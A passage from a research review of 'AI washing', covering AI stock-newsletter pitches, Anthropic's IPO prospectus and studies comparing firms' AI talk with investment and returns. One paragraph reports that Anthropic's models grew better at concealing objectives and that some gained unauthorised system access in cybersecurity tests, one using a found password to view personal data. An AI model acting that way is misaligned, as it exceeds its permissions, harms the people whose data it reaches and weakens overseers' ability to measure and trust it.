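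A publisher that sincerely believes AI will multiply its readers' money tenfold may generally say so. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company's registration statement, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. Stansberry was sued for inventing a source, and a writer who had only predicted that USEC's stock would double would have been much harder to sue.

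### Six AI pitches

The six pitches compared here come from four publishers. Four of the pitches date from 2026 and two are undated. They are examples, not a random sample, so they cannot show how common any claim is. The comparison covers the full sales text of each pitch, which is available online, but not any separate disclaimers.

Chaikin Analytics' *The AI Industry's Secret Roadmap* offers a way to profit from the AI developer Anthropic before it goes public. It calls the technology "Project Tengu", a name based on details in leaked source code. In *A Message from Investorplace Media*, Navellier recommends a company connected with a supposed Musk plan called "Project Apex". A second Navellier email with the same title begins with a visit to Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club, and describes a data centre Musk is building in Memphis.

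Two more pitches advertise The Motley Fool's newsletter. Stock Advisor's *What in the world could be worth that much?* promises a small company behind the AI boom, and Stock Advisor (2026) promises an "AI Master Key". TrendLabs' *AI Dark Money Summit* invites readers to an online event on 24 June.

| Pitch | Claims about a company | Claims about the technology | Dates | AI leaders mentioned | Risks other than missing out |
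|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaikin Analytics | A small firm at about $40 a share is a "back door" into Anthropic | It will start a "4,200% tech boom" and affect $500 trillion in wealth | Anthropic's 2026 listing | Huang, Amodei, Zuckerberg | Lost jobs, ruined companies, void Anthropic shares |
| Navellier, Project Apex | A "tiny company" is the "secret weapon" of four technology giants | 300 million jobs will disappear | "Starting NOW" | Musk, Nvidia's chief executive | Lost jobs |
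| Navellier, Mar-a-Lago | One share is at the centre of the trend | It could add $23 trillion to the world economy | Buy in 2026 | Musk, Huang | None |
| Stock Advisor, small company | Manufacturers are "wholly dependent" on one firm | It will create the first trillionaire | Regret in five years | Robin Li of Baidu | None |
| Stock Advisor, Master Key | A firm has a "stranglehold" on the boom and $12 billion of orders | AI is a $15.7 trillion "Gold Rush" | None | None | "Only time will tell" |
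| TrendLabs | A small group of shares could return up to 24 times the stake | A secret technology will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution | A one-month window | Hassabis, Altman, Zuckerberg | None |

In all six pitches, the publisher makes large claims about AI but withholds the name of the stock. None of the pitches contains a prediction that AI will be able to do a specific thing by a specific date. The deadlines are for the reader, who is told to buy in 2026 or join before registration closes. Nobody can calculate expectation error for a forecast of $23 trillion in extra wealth, because the calculation requires a measurable AI ability.

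Some of the sums began as more careful estimates. The $15.7 trillion matches a 2017 forecast by the accountancy firm PwC that AI could add up to that amount to the world economy in 2030. Stock Advisor omits the source, the year and the words "up to". In a 2024 pitch, Manward Press credits PwC but spreads the gain over "the next decade". It also cites an economist called "Robert Hanson", apparently Robin Hanson, for the idea that AI could make the economy grow 250 times faster.

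A Chaikin Analytics pitch quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as predicting that AI will raise the world's GDP to $500 trillion. Elsewhere, the pitch refers instead to an effect on "$500 trillion in global wealth". The two claims are not equivalent, because GDP is what the world produces in a year and wealth is what people own at a given moment.

Navellier writes that Goldman Sachs "just predicted" that 300 million jobs would disappear. The bank's economists published that number in March 2023 as an estimate of the full-time jobs that AI could expose to automation. They thought AI was more likely to assist workers than replace them in most of those jobs. A reader who believed Navellier's version would expect far more unemployment than the economists did.

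Pitches can also stay in use after their facts are out of date. Surplice, in *CEO Says This Is Worth 35 Amazons*, quotes a forecast by the head of ARK Investments that AI could reach $17 trillion in market value. A Canadian version, Butler, in *CEO Says This Is Worth "35 Amazons*, dates the forecast to 2017. The comparison values Amazon at about $486 billion. Amazon has since passed $2 trillion, and at that value the forecast equals at most eight and a half Amazons. Both the Australian version and the newer Stock Advisor pitch cite Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, but his stake in the company is $12.9 million in the first and "multi-billion" in the second.

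In five of the six pitches, the publisher cites the heads of AI or chip companies to make its claims more credible. TrendLabs quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying "it's going to be 10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He was talking about AI, but TrendLabs applies the quote to a secret technology, most likely biotechnology, that AI is supposedly improving. TrendLabs also claims that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put his entire liquid net worth into one company in that field. Altman told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that he had split it between two companies, one of which worked on nuclear fusion.

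The recommended companies are much larger than those in most pump and dumps. Stock Advisor describes its pick as less than 2% the size of Nvidia, which it values at $4.9 trillion, so the company could be worth up to $98 billion. Navellier's "tiny company" is 49 times smaller than Tesla. If Tesla is worth $1.4 trillion, the company is worth about $29 billion. A month before its spike, Inno Holdings was worth about $648,000. Newsletter readers alone would find it much harder to push up the share price of a company as large as the recommended ones. These companies also presumably have real businesses, and people who buy their shares may do well.

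Navellier also promises proof that his firm has invested $358 million in the trend. He presents this as a sign of conviction, but it gives him a financial reason to want other people to buy. His claim that his system "would've returned 13,126% in backtests" is weak evidence that it works, because a backtest applies a trading rule to old prices, and someone who tries enough rules will find one that would have worked.

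Some of the claims are well supported. Chaikin Analytics cites a forecast that Anthropic's annualised revenue would reach $50 billion by the end of June 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's revenue at $16.8 billion for the following three months, or about $67 billion a year. Navellier's free article about factory robots also looks reasonable. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, published that November, Google DeepMind described a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A reader who dismissed everything in these promotions would underestimate AI.

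Navellier warns of a "labor crisis", and Chaikin Analytics expects AI to destroy thousands of jobs, companies and business models, but both present the upheaval as a reason to invest. Chaikin Analytics also warns that some privately traded Anthropic shares may be void, which makes its own tip look safer. None of the four publishers mentions misuse of AI or loss of human control. Only Stock Advisor hints that its recommended share could fall, saying "only time will tell".

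Chaikin Analytics treats a safety measure as a selling point. It quotes its founder as saying that Anthropic's strongest model is "potentially so disruptive" that only selected companies can use it. The description fits Claude Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, recounts that Anthropic restricted this model in April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability. The pitch does not explain why Anthropic restricted the model.

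These texts show what readers were told but not what they believed. After reading the same email, one person could become convinced that AI will take their job, another could buy the share, and a third could decide that talk about AI is mostly advertising. Because the publishers combine a story about AI with a tip about one company, both inflation and redirection are plausible, and choosing between them requires evidence from readers.

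### Research on promotional text, spam and influencers

Nobody seems to have published a large, systematic count of AI claims in newsletter pitches. Researchers have mostly examined whether recommendations made money or moved prices. Andrew Metrick's *Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data* (1999) tested the stock picks of 153 investment newsletters and found no significant evidence that they beat the market. That sample is old, but even then a list of past winners would have been weak evidence of a newsletter's skill. Both Stock Advisor and Navellier advertise that they recommended Nvidia in 2005, and neither pitch lists the publisher's failed recommendations.

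Spam has a clearer link to manipulation. In *Spam Works* (2007), Laura Frieder and Jonathan Zittrain matched emails promoting penny stocks with trading records. People who bought a stock on the day of heaviest promotion and sold it two days after the promotion ended lost about 5.5% on average, before brokerage fees. The emails promoted all kinds of companies, so the study does not show whether mentioning a fashionable technology makes spam more effective.

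On social media, popularity is a poor guide to skill. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 29,000 people who posted about shares on StockTwits. The researchers classed 28% as skilled, 16% as unskilled and 56% as "antiskilled", meaning their advice did worse than chance. Following the skilled group produced abnormal returns of 2.6% a month, compared with −2.3% for the antiskilled group. The unskilled and antiskilled influencers had more followers than the skilled ones.

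These classifications depend on share prices. An influencer may describe AI accurately and still recommend an overpriced company, so the study cannot show how many posts were wrong about AI. Researchers could measure that directly by coding claims about what AI can do and comparing them with test results from the same month.

*Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (2023), by Shimon Kogan, Tobias Moskowitz and Marina Niessner, compares trading before and after the SEC exposed the secretly paid articles in 2017. Afterwards, retail investors traded less in response to all articles on the affected websites, including legitimate ones. For small companies, trading volume fell by nearly a quarter. This resembles discounting, since the exposure of some false articles apparently reduced trust in true ones. But investors came to distrust writing about shares on particular websites, and they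 may have kept the same views about the technologies involved.

### The same company in a prospectus

Anthropic, the subject of the Chaikin Analytics pitch, has since published its own account of the risks. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC, the prospectus required of companies selling shares to the public for the first time. The filing is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

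Anthropic's claims about the importance of AI in its prospectus are at least as strong as those of the newsletter publishers. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's prediction that AI will transform every sector of the economy and have a greater impact than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet.

In its S-1, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its most capable models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. It concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already circumvented them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also warns that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make their safety harder to measure. The insurance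 industry as a whole might not be able to cover a catastrophic accident.

Anthropic also describes past incidents. Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

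The law explains much of the contrast. A company is liable for a material omission from its registration statement, even an innocent one, and specific warnings make it harder for shareholders to sue later. A newsletter publisher has no comparable duty to list ways AI could go wrong. Anthropic's leaders have also talked publicly about these dangers for years, so legal caution is probably not their only reason for disclosing them.

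The length of the risk section is a weak measure of danger. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many different risks. Mills reports that the risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, is 50,400 words long. Many of Anthropic's warnings are also about ordinary business matters, such as paying for more computing power than its customers turn out to need.

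Two critics think the prospectus still tells readers too little about the dangers of AI. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. The sentence does begin "Concerns have been raised", and it doesn't state how likely Anthropic considers a catastrophe. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the document concentrates on harm to shareholders, and calls for a second prospectus about harm to everyone else.

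Few small investors are likely to read all 335 pages, but they may well have seen the warnings in the news. They can also find free investment articles with a different tone. After Anthropic's shares began trading, Insider Monkey published *Anthropic (ANT) is Rocketing to the Moon* and asked in the headline whether it was too late "to Ride the Boom".

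## Studies comparing companies' AI talk with their investment and share prices

Companies also promote their AI in annual reports and in earnings calls, the quarterly calls in which executives present results to investors. Transcripts exist for thousands of firms, so researchers can compare what each firm said about AI with its spending, hiring and share price movements. These studies cover far more companies than the SEC's cases, but they can usually show only that a firm talked about AI a lot and seemed to do little with it, whereas an investigator can establish that a statement was false.

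### Scoring talk and substance

In *AI Washing* (2025), Boyuan Li, a finance researcher at the University of Florida, compared what 721 US listed companies said about AI ("talk") with what they did ("walk") between 2016 and mid-2024. Li left out technology firms, firms with fewer than 100 employees in the data, and firms that never mentioned AI.

To measure talk, Li trained a language program on each year's transcripts to find the 100 terms that executives used most like "AI", each with a similarity score. ChatGPT then read the passages containing those terms, and Li kept only those in which a firm described current, in-house AI investment that needed skilled staff. The score is:

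AI talk = 100 × Σ (similarity × number of uses) / total words

If an executive speaks 5,000 words and uses one term with a similarity of 0.8 five times and another with a similarity of 0.4 five times, the score is 100 × (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.4) / 5,000 = 0.12. That is very high for this sample, in which at least three-quarters of the scores are zero.

To measure substance, Li used employees' online CVs:

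AI walk = 100 × AI-related positions this quarter / all positions with descriptions last quarter

A firm with four AI-related positions per 1,000 scores 0.4, about the sample average.

Both scores contain errors. ChatGPT judged the passages only by what executives said, so a detailed lie would pass the filter at least as easily as a truthful account. Employees write their own CVs and may also exaggerate their AI skills. A firm that uses contractors to build its AI will appear not to have invested in it.

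Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, applied a similar method to about 2,300 companies on China's mainland exchanges from early 2018 to mid-2025. Their sample has 45,128 company-quarters and excludes financial and information technology firms. Their talk score is:

AI Washing Risk Score = keyword density × (1 + exaggeration)

Keyword density measures how prominent 142 AI terms are in a company's reports and presentations. Qwen-VL, an AI model that reads images and text, scores exaggeration from 0 to 1. A chart with specific technical details that match the text scores near 0, and a stock photo beside a grand claim scores near 1. On 500 documents, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings.

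Because the score multiplies keyword density by an exaggeration factor, a company that never exaggerates can look worse than one that always does. A company with a keyword density of 0.9 and no exaggeration scores 0.9, while one with a density of 0.4 and the maximum exaggeration scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

Wen and Guo's substance score combines three quantities: the share of invention patents among a company's new patents, its spending on software and similar assets relative to revenue, and research staff's share of total pay. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, sets the weights to capture as much of the variation in all three as possible. None of the three is specific to AI, so a car-parts maker with new valve patents can score well without using any AI, and a hospital chain that rents an excellent AI service may score badly.

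Wen and Guo flag a company for AI washing in a given quarter if its AI talk is in the top 30% of its industry and its average investment over the next four quarters is in the bottom half. They flag 12.4% of company-quarters, but the rule would flag about 15% (0.30 × 0.50) even if talk and investment were unrelated. The 12.4% therefore mostly reflects where they set the cut-offs, and newspapers should not quote it as the share of Chinese companies that lie about AI.

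Companies that say little about AI are also hard to classify. *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (2026), which sorted 1,067 investment advisers' brochures by whether they disclosed using AI, cautions that an adviser with no detected disclosure may still use it. Researchers now use language models for much of this sorting. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, because there were too many passages to classify by hand. If such a model tends to mistake technical vocabulary for substance, a larger sample won't remove the error, because the model will still tend to overrate companies whose writers use that vocabulary fluently.

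### A detector for text, images and video

Wen and Guo also built a system that checks individual claims, described in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*. The data cover 88,412 company-quarters from 4,892 Chinese firms, with 312,891 images and 48,700 hours of video. The system extracts factual claims about AI from a company's text, finds the most relevant images and video clips, and classifies each as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. It then compares the claims with the company's AI patents, job advertisements, research spending and purchases of computing equipment.

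In tests on data from 2024 and 2025, 89.1% of the company-quarters the system flagged were labelled as AI washing (its precision), and it flagged 87.4% of all company-quarters with that label (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.882, compared with 0.742 for the best rival system. On SEC filings, the system's F1 score fell to 0.798.

These figures measure how well the detector agrees with the labels, so they are only as reliable as the labels. Wen and Guo first used a rule to pick out candidates with a lot of AI talk and little AI investment. Six experts, including two former officials of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), then reviewed 8,000 observations, and the researchers compared the labels with 1,247 company-quarters in which the regulator had confirmed violations. Because investment data helped create the labels and is also an input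 to the detector, the detector can partly succeed by relearning the rule. Without the investment data, its F1 score was 0.818, still better than its rivals.

The number of candidates is also odd. To qualify, an observation had to be above the 75th percentile for AI talk for its industry and year, and below the 25th percentile for investment. At most a quarter of the 88,412 observations, or 22,103, can meet the first condition, yet the rule produced 21,847 candidates. About 99% of the observations with the most AI talk would therefore have to be among those with the lowest investment. In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, companies that talked more about AI invested slightly more than others. The studies measure investment differently, but that hardly explains so large a conflict.

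The confirmed violations are a more independent test, and the detector found 89.1% of them. But a regulator had already caught these cases, perhaps because they were easy to recognise.

The judgement can be hard. In one example, a manufacturer said that its AI defect detection was "fully deployed" on 12 production lines with 99.7% accuracy. The system treated a video of a human inspector checking flagged components as a contradiction, although a factory can deploy AI on every line and still have people check what it finds. The company's lack of AI patents, AI job advertisements and significant research spending was better evidence against the claim.

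Wen and Guo examined 400 of the detector's errors. In 41% of the false alarms, an early-stage company's sincere ambitions had been flagged as deceit. Wen and Guo recommend that experts review the detector's results before anyone acts on them. In a very small trial with 14 regulatory analysts, those who received the detector's reports found more true cases and finished 43% faster.

### Do companies that talk about AI invest in it?

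Companies that talk more about AI than others also tend to invest more. Wen and Guo found that one standard deviation of extra talk was associated with 0.052 standard deviations of extra investment in the following quarter. When they compared each company only with itself at other times, the figure fell to 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. Li similarly found that a US company's talk over the previous two years did not predict its AI hiring.

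Both results can hold because large, well-funded companies consistently talk about AI and invest in it a lot. A change in how much one of them talks about AI is then a poor guide to what it will do next. But small investors usually want to choose between companies, and AI talk helps a little with that.

In Li's data, companies' AI talk predicted their later hiring before 2019 but not afterwards. Among companies in China with poor access to finance, more AI talk was followed by slightly less investment three quarters later (0.022 standard deviations). Wen and Guo interpret this as companies using talk as a cheap substitute for spending. Companies that tried and failed to raise money for AI projects would produce the same pattern.

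Executives' incentives offer better evidence of opportunism. Li compared companies whose chief executives' wealth depended heavily on the share price with companies where it depended little on the share price. After the launch of ChatGPT, AI talk rose by 0.88 standard deviations more in the first group, but there was no measurable difference in AI hiring. Wen and Guo found that the companies they flagged for AI washing had also talked unusually often about blockchain and the metaverse a few years earlier.

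### How an event study works

To find out whether AI talk moves a share price, researchers have to estimate how the share would have moved without it. The usual method is an event study, which compares the actual return around an announcement with an expected return. The market model calculates the expected return from the share's past relationship with the market:

Expected return = α + β × market return

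Here α is the share's average daily return when the market does not move, and β is how strongly the share's return responds to the market's. Researchers estimate both using data from before the event. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. In the example below, α is 0.1% and β is 1.5.

| Day | Market return | Share return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
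| Before the call | +0.4% | +1.0% | +0.7% | +0.3% |
| Day of the call | +1.0% | +4.0% | +1.6% | +2.4% |
| After the call | −0.6% | −1.2% | −0.8% | −0.4% |

These add up to a cumulative abnormal return of 2.3%. Li used a simpler version that subtracts the market return directly, and Wen and Guo measured returns against the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese shares. In the example, subtracting the market return gives 3.8% − 0.8% = 3.0%, which overstates the effect of the call because this share normally moves more than the market.

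For longer periods, researchers use the buy-and-hold abnormal return, which compounds gains and losses. If a share rises 10% and then falls 20%, its holder ends with 1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88 of the original stake. If the market rises 2% and then 3%, an index investor ends with 1.02 × 1.03 ≈ 1.05. The abnormal return is 0.88 − 1.05, or about −17%.

Researchers who use a market benchmark can also mistake the effect of general AI news for the effect of one company's news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares that usually move with AI news outperformed others by more around major model releases. If a company praises its AI on a call in the same week as such a release, researchers may attribute to the call a gain that AI-related shares made together. Li reduced this problem by comparing companies within the same industry and quarter.

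### Early gains and later losses

In China, each standard-deviation increase in AI talk was associated with an abnormal return of about 1.3% over the seven days around an earnings announcement. Companies that Wen and Guo flagged for AI washing gained about as much from this talk as other companies did. Dot-com names once raised share prices in a similar way, regardless of what the companies did.

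The difference appeared over 180 days. At the flagged companies, returns were about 7.1% lower for each standard deviation of extra AI talk, while at the others there was no measurable link. Returns were 4.9% higher for each standard deviation of substantive investment. Wen and Guo describe the initial gain as lasting three to six months, but they tested it over only seven days.

Li's US estimates below are for a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk or hiring. Talk is "empty" if the company had no AI-related positions in any of the next four quarters.

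| Period after the call | Talk with AI staff | Empty talk | AI hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days around the call | +0.25% | +0.13% | −0.3% |
| 180 trading days | +0.9% | 0.0% | +5.4% |
| 270 trading days | +1.5% | −0.6% | +24.2% |
| 360 trading days | +1.4% | −1.2% | +25.2% |

The gap in returns between companies whose AI talk was backed and those whose talk was empty is statistically significant only at 270 and 360 days. The companies with empty talk had modest losses, and most of the gap comes from gains they missed. An initial gain of 0.25% adds $2.5 million to the value of a $1 billion company, which is tiny compared with the jumps in Allbirds and Inno shares.

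These numbers also depend on the definitions. A later conference poster by Li, also titled *AI Washing*, reports that talk of all kinds led to a loss of 1.9% within a year, and that hiring led to a gain of 9.3%, compared with about 25% in the 2025 draft. The poster counts talk about future plans, whereas the draft counted talk about current projects. Hiring still predicts gains, but the exact size is unreliable.

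*Speculation in the Age of AI* (2025), a conference paper, ranks companies by their AI talk in earnings calls and by their AI efforts, and treats the gap between the two ranks as AI washing. Shares of companies with a large gap were overvalued for about three quarters and lost the excess over the next seven. This reversal took well over a year, while another study found one within 180 days. The difference in timing makes it harder to attribute all the losses to a single process in which investors discover the truth.

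*Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, by Basnet, Elias and colleagues, found that a company's market value rose relative to its assets after it first published a concrete plan for AI, but that vague mentions had no effect. The researchers read the annual reports of large and medium-sized US companies from 2005 to 2018 and sorted mentions of AI by hand. About 60% of the mentions were "actionable", meaning that they described concrete plans.

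This conflicts with the other studies less than it seems to. Annual valuations cannot show a gain that lasts a few days, and the data end before the current boom. An actionable plan is also specific but may be untrue. For example, Saniger's alleged account of how Nate's AI completed purchases would presumably have counted as concrete.

### What institutions and small investors did

Wen and Guo found that institutions with short holding periods bought more shares in companies that talked more about AI, especially companies flagged for AI washing. Long-term institutions, such as social security funds and large mutual funds, instead held larger stakes in companies that invested more substantively in AI. Among flagged companies, they held smaller stakes in those that talked more about AI.

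Wen and Guo suggest that long-term investors detected AI washing by visiting companies, but they report no results that test this. They also refer to later selling by retail investors, without measuring retail trading.

In the United States, Li identified 98 funds that specialise in AI companies. On average, 0.28 more of these funds held a company's shares when its AI hiring was one standard deviation higher. Talking about AI was associated with 0.05 more funds holding the shares if the company had AI staff, and with no increase if it had none. Institutional funds as a whole also seemed to discount AI talk from companies without AI staff, though the evidence for this is weaker.

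If these professionals avoided the worst companies, other investors must have held the shares, though not necessarily small investors. The best available clue is in *Speculation in the Age of AI*, which found that the reversals were larger for companies with low institutional ownership. Individuals own more of these companies, but fewer analysts follow them, and their shares are harder for short sellers to borrow because institutions do most of the lending. Any of these differences could explain the larger reversals.

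A direct test would use individual investors' buy and sell orders. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) uses such orders to study a different question, whether ChatGPT makes small investors trade alike. If their buying predicts a lasting price rise, they probably had good information, and if the rise soon disappears, they probably overreacted. None of the AI-washing studies separates small investors' orders in this way.

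### What a price reversal can show

Much of the evidence that seems to show deception, such as a share price that rises after a company praises its AI and later falls, also fits other explanations.

The most serious problem with both Li's and Wen and Guo's definitions of AI washing is that they depend on what happens after a company's statement. For example, a furniture maker might sincerely announce an AI project in January, then lose its largest customer in March, cancel the project and see its shares fall. The researchers would classify the January statement as AI washing and count the fall as a correction of false talk, although the lost customer caused both the cancellation and the fall. To avoid this, they would have to define AI washing using only information available on the day of the statement.

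Attention could cause the early rise. A mention of AI may draw in people who had never considered buying the company's shares, and the price may drift back when their interest fades, even if the company's claims were true. Mirova, an asset manager, summarises research in which talk about generative AI was associated with unusually high trading volume and larger price movements around earnings calls. Increased attention could explain this, but so could investors learning something important. Companies also talked more about AI after their shares had done well, although that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for other company characteristics.

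Limits on short selling can produce a reversal even when investors are right on average. Suppose half of them think a share is worth $8 and half think it is worth $12. If the pessimists cannot bet against it and the optimists have enough money to buy all the shares, the price will be close to $12. When better information arrives, it falls to $10, the average of the original estimates. Wen and Guo mention such limits as a reason corrections take time, but they don't test them. They could compare Chinese shares that investors are allowed to sell short with similar shares that they are not.

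Some companies may talk about AI before they increase their investment. Research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, as reported by CIO Dive, found that about 95% of the discussion of AI and productivity on US earnings calls concerned future gains, compared with about 75% of other discussion of productivity. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, found that US companies that spoke positively about AI increased their investment more slowly than others in 2023, but about 25 percentage points faster in the first three quarters of 2025. A study that ended in 2023 would have missed this later growth.

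That delay excuses fewer companies than it seems to. In 2025, firms positive about AI added 11 percentage points to the growth of physical investment. The largest 1% of companies accounted for 10 of those points, and most of that came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Smaller companies may be renting AI from these large companies, which would barely appear in their own investment or hiring.

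The best evidence of deliberate hype comes from companies about to sell new shares. According to Li's poster, companies talked sharply more about AI on earnings calls in the week before a share sale, without any increase in AI hiring. The share price gain from AI talk was about seven times as large as at other times. Companies also sell shares to fund new projects, which they would naturally describe, but the timing gives executives a clear reason to exaggerate. The increase in talk is also much harder to explain as a response to a later setback.

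Even in these cases, the misled investors may have been wrong only about the company and not about AI. The price studies are therefore consistent with redirection, but they do not measure whether investors' expectations of AI were wrong.

Zhang and Damani (2026), in *The Cost of AI Washing*, come closer to testing whether investors discount AI claims. They found that cryptocurrency tokens with an AI label fell more in price than other tokens after early enforcement actions over AI washing, but that the reaction had weakened by the third action. Investors may have become more suspicious of AI labels, or they may have feared that regulators would turn to crypto next.

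### Effects on innovation

Wen and Guo argue that AI washing harms innovation by directing money and talent to companies that talk well. In industries where the average talk score was one point higher, companies applied for about 12% fewer invention patents the next year and 15% fewer the year after. It is unclear which causes which, because companies in an industry that is running out of ideas may talk about AI to compensate. The patent counts also include all inventions, not just those involving AI.

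Li found that companies that hired more AI staff later filed more AI patents, and that those patents were more valuable and received more citations. Each standard deviation increase in AI talk was associated with about 3% fewer AI patents. Basnet and colleagues found that companies increased their research spending and patenting after disclosing AI plans. These results suggest that empty AI talk goes with less innovation at the company itself, but they offer little support for the claim that it suppresses innovation elsewhere.

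### How far the Chinese results carry over

In both countries, more talk about AI does not lead a company to invest more, and an early share price gain later fades or reverses for companies that do not back their talk with investment. But Wen and Guo modelled their study on Li's and also defined AI washing by later investment, so the matching results are weaker confirmation than two independently designed studies would provide.

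The price effects would probably differ in size in the United States. Individuals do much more of the trading in mainland China, and short selling is more restricted there, so overpricing could be larger and last longer. Most shares on the main boards in Shanghai and Shenzhen also cannot move by more than 10% in a day, so Inno's one-day spike could not have happened there, and prices can take several days to reflect news. A seven-day window therefore makes more sense in China than in New York.

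The findings about long-term investors are even more specific to China. State-run social security funds have no close equivalent among American shareholders, and the two countries also differ in their disclosure rules and in relations between companies and officials. A Chinese company may exaggerate its AI to win government support as well as to please investors.

Neither country's results apply well to the tiny companies that promoters favour. Li included only companies that hold earnings calls and have at least 100 employees in the data. Wen and Guo excluded companies that Chinese exchanges had flagged as financially distressed. Both studies also left out technology companies, so they mostly cover established businesses, such as manufacturers and retailers, talking about AI to their own shareholders.

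## Experiments on how people respond to claims about AI

Unlike share prices, experiments can separate beliefs about a company from beliefs about AI, because researchers randomly choose who reads a claim and then ask everyone the same questions. Several teams have tested responses to AI claims, AI labels and AI-themed investment offers, mostly measuring attitudes to a company, how much people invested and how far they followed advice. None of the experiments described here measured what participants believed AI in general could do.

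### Boasting about AI and hiding it

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, compared companies that overstate their use of AI with companies that hide it. They call both practices AI washing, although the term normally covers only the first. Their 401 American participants imagined buying health insurance from a fictitious company that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. They then read that they had fallen ill, that the insurer had paid less than they expected, and whether it had used AI to calculate their coverage. About 100 people read each of the four versions and rated the company, their likelihood of renewing and their sense of betrayal from 1 to 7.

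| What the insurer claimed and did | Attitude to the company | Likelihood of renewing | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed AI, used it | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Claimed AI, did not use it | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Denied AI, used it | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| Denied AI, did not use it | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

Participants rated the insurer that overstated its use of AI almost the same as the one that truthfully claimed to use it. The difference in attitude was 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. They rated the insurer that hid its use of AI 0.97 standard deviations lower than the one that truthfully denied using any, which is a large effect.

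Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla suggest that people have seen so many AI claims in advertising that they expect companies to boast, but find it suspicious when a company hides its AI. The researchers did not ask participants how much boasting they expected, so the study did not test this explanation. They found that feelings of betrayal statistically accounted for part of the reaction to hidden AI, but this does not explain why boasting caused no extra betrayal.

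The ratings also fit a simpler account, in which people dislike being lied to and dislike having AI calculate their coverage. If any lie lowers the attitude rating by 0.66 points and the use of AI lowers it by 0.61, the insurer that hides its AI should score 1.27 points below the honest insurer without AI. The boastful insurer loses 0.66 points for lying but avoids the 0.61-point loss for using AI, so it should score 0.05 points below the honest AI user. Both gaps match the table. Participants may therefore have punished both lies equally, and their relief at the absence of AI may have offset the penalty for boasting.

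An investor is unlikely to feel that relief, because someone who buys a share for the company's claimed AI loses what they paid for when the claim proves false. Repeating the experiment with a product whose buyers wanted AI would make the results more relevant to investors. Leaving out the disappointing insurance payment would also help, because the payment kept all four attitude ratings below the midpoint of 4 and left little room for them to fall.

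The researchers recorded participants' existing attitudes to AI as a control. Repeating the questions at the end would have provided a small test of whether exposing a false claim leads to discounting.

### Enthusiastic wording and suspicion

Other participants did react badly when they suspected AI washing. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) took real statements about AI from projects on Kickstarter, where people pledge money to help creators make products. They used a language model to reverse one feature of each statement, such as its emotional tone, while changing the rest as little as possible. In each of four online experiments, participants read one version and rated how willing they would be to pledge.

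| Feature of the statement | Willingness to pledge, high version | Willingness to pledge, low version | Suspicion of AI washing, high version | Suspicion of AI washing, low version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Authenticity | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Detail | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Amount of AI used | 1.9 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Effusive praise for AI more than doubled suspicion and made people less willing to pledge, while detailed, authentic-sounding statements reduced suspicion and made people more willing to pledge. This is some evidence that readers don't ignore boasting. But detailed statements can also be false, so a promoter could get the same benefit by inventing technical details.

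The effects are probably smaller than they look. Wang and Liang analysed only the 266 participants who correctly identified the version they had read, which excluded about one in six people, judging by the success rates they report. In the experiment on emotion, this excluded participants who read the gushing version but did not find it excessive, and these may have been the people it persuaded. Each experiment also had fewer than 70 participants left.

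In the experiment on the amount of AI used, participants objected to AI itself. Heavy use reduced willingness to pledge from 4.6 to 1.9, mainly because participants thought the creator was less competent. Suspicion of AI washing rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance. The objection to AI may be specific to creative projects, where backers often want to pay for human work.

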